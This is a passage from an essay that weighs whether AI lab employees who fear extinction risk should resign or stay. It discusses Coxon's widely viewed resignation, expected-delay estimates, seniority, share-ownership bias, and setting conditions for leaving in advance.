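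Coxon's attempt to persuade may have mattered more than the loss of his labour. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Coxon's post got more than 100 million views within days, compared with about a million for Sharma's in its first 48 hours. Within about two days, US senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

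The estimate of a two-hour delay leaves out any such effect. A 1 in 340 chance of bringing about a law that delays the whole industry by 30 days also gives an expected delay of about two hours. If a public resignation has a better chance than that, its main effect is as a warning. But most resignations will reach far fewer people than Coxon's did, and he could not have known that his would reach so many. Lichtenberg notes that more senior people had said much the same before. He thinks Coxon's timing was good because the public had turned against new data centres, and that luck may have helped the post spread.

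Coxon helped to make models more capable, while Hubinger, who shares his fears but stayed, leads research on controlling them. The Next Web overlooks this difference when it suggests that Coxon rejected the reasoning behind the race and Hubinger accepted it. Marks, who also stayed, wrote that he works on safety at Anthropic because he hopes to reduce the chance of extinction. All three could be acting rightly on the same beliefs about the danger.

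### Seniority, skill and influence

Rare skill strengthens whatever reason a person's work already gives them to leave or stay. If a few researchers account for most of the progress in capabilities, each of them would be hard to replace and has a much stronger reason to leave than the engineer does. An exceptional safety researcher has a stronger reason to stay if she couldn't do the same work elsewhere. Independent research groups and government institutes now employ safety researchers too, though these organizations may not have access to the newest models.

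Seniority matters more for what a person can decide than for how much she produces. A chief scientist who can postpone a release has a reason to stay that a new recruit doesn't. Marks says that more senior staff tend to be more worried about AI, so the people with the most influence should also be the most inclined to use that influence. Their companies are still racing, which suggests either that influence inside a company is weaker than it looks to junior staff, or that senior people are using theirs for something other than slowing down.

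An engineer who hopes to change her company from within can use the 1 in 340 figure as a threshold. If staying gives her a better chance than that of causing a 30-day delay she couldn't cause from outside, the expected delay makes up for the two hours her work contributes. The delay has to cover the whole industry, because a rival might overtake her company if it paused alone. 80,000 Hours advises against taking a job mainly to influence a company's culture or decisions, and treats any such influence as a bonus.

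Some people stay so that they can raise the alarm if they see something terrible. This plan has a similar weakness. Companies restrict their most sensitive information to trusted staff, so someone who goes public will probably lose access and get only one chance to raise the alarm. She may find each warning sign too ambiguous to justify using that chance.

### Pay and equity

An employee who owns shares in her company has a financial reason to believe that she should stay. Even a small bias can matter. On the earlier figures, whether she should resign can depend on whether she is 60 or 50 percent confident that delay lowers the risk of extinction, and she would hardly notice if owning shares shifted her confidence by that much.

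Coxon gave up shares as well as his salary when he left Anthropic. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left after only four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have become his to keep. He said that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but his warning covered both companies, so those shares gave him a reason to keep quiet. His sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, though it doesn't show that he was right.

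Carlsmith decided to accept shares in Anthropic, at least for now. He admits that they give him a conflict of interest, especially if the company has to choose between safety and commercial success. He weighed this against the good he could do by donating money, and the freedom and security it would bring him and his family. He plans to arrange his finances so that he can comfortably afford to leave and wouldn't suffer if the shares lost their value.

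An Anthropic employee who took part in the online discussion of Carlsmith's decision said they had hardly ever thought about the value of their shares when they argued for costly safety measures. Someone replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee agreed, but thought that status and the opinions of colleagues were stronger sources of bias. If so, a researcher who gave up her shares to avoid bias would also need to keep talking to people outside the industry who disagree with her.

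### Deciding in advance when to leave

An employee can protect herself against these pressures by deciding, before she joins or before her shares vest, what would make her leave. Otherwise she may adjust to each new development and keep putting off her resignation.

Carlsmith has set a condition of this kind for himself. He agreed with Anthropic that he could write about AI without its approval, except on his work there, and he would treat losing that freedom in practice as a strong reason to leave. He is less specific about when Anthropic should leave the race. Karnofsky has also declined to name a level of capability at which he would stop. He told Wiblin that he would stop if a model able to do unlimited harm showed clear signs of malice, but that in less clear cases his decision would depend on what a pause could achieve. That may be sensible for somebody running a company, but it makes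 wishful thinking easy.

A useful condition is one that the employee will be able to recognise when it is met. She might decide to leave if the company releases a model against the advice of its own safety team, if it moves her from safety to capabilities work, or if she can't name a single decision she has improved in a year. Such conditions are sometimes met. The Next Web notes that in February 2026 Anthropic abandoned a unilateral commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models. Anyone who had joined because of that commitment then had to decide whether it had really been a condition of staying.

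The condition should be somewhat flexible, because an employee may learn something that makes it obsolete. But she could require herself to explain any change to a friend who has no shares in the company. She could also tell her colleagues her condition. Some may have the same one, and they would then know they wouldn't be leaving alone.
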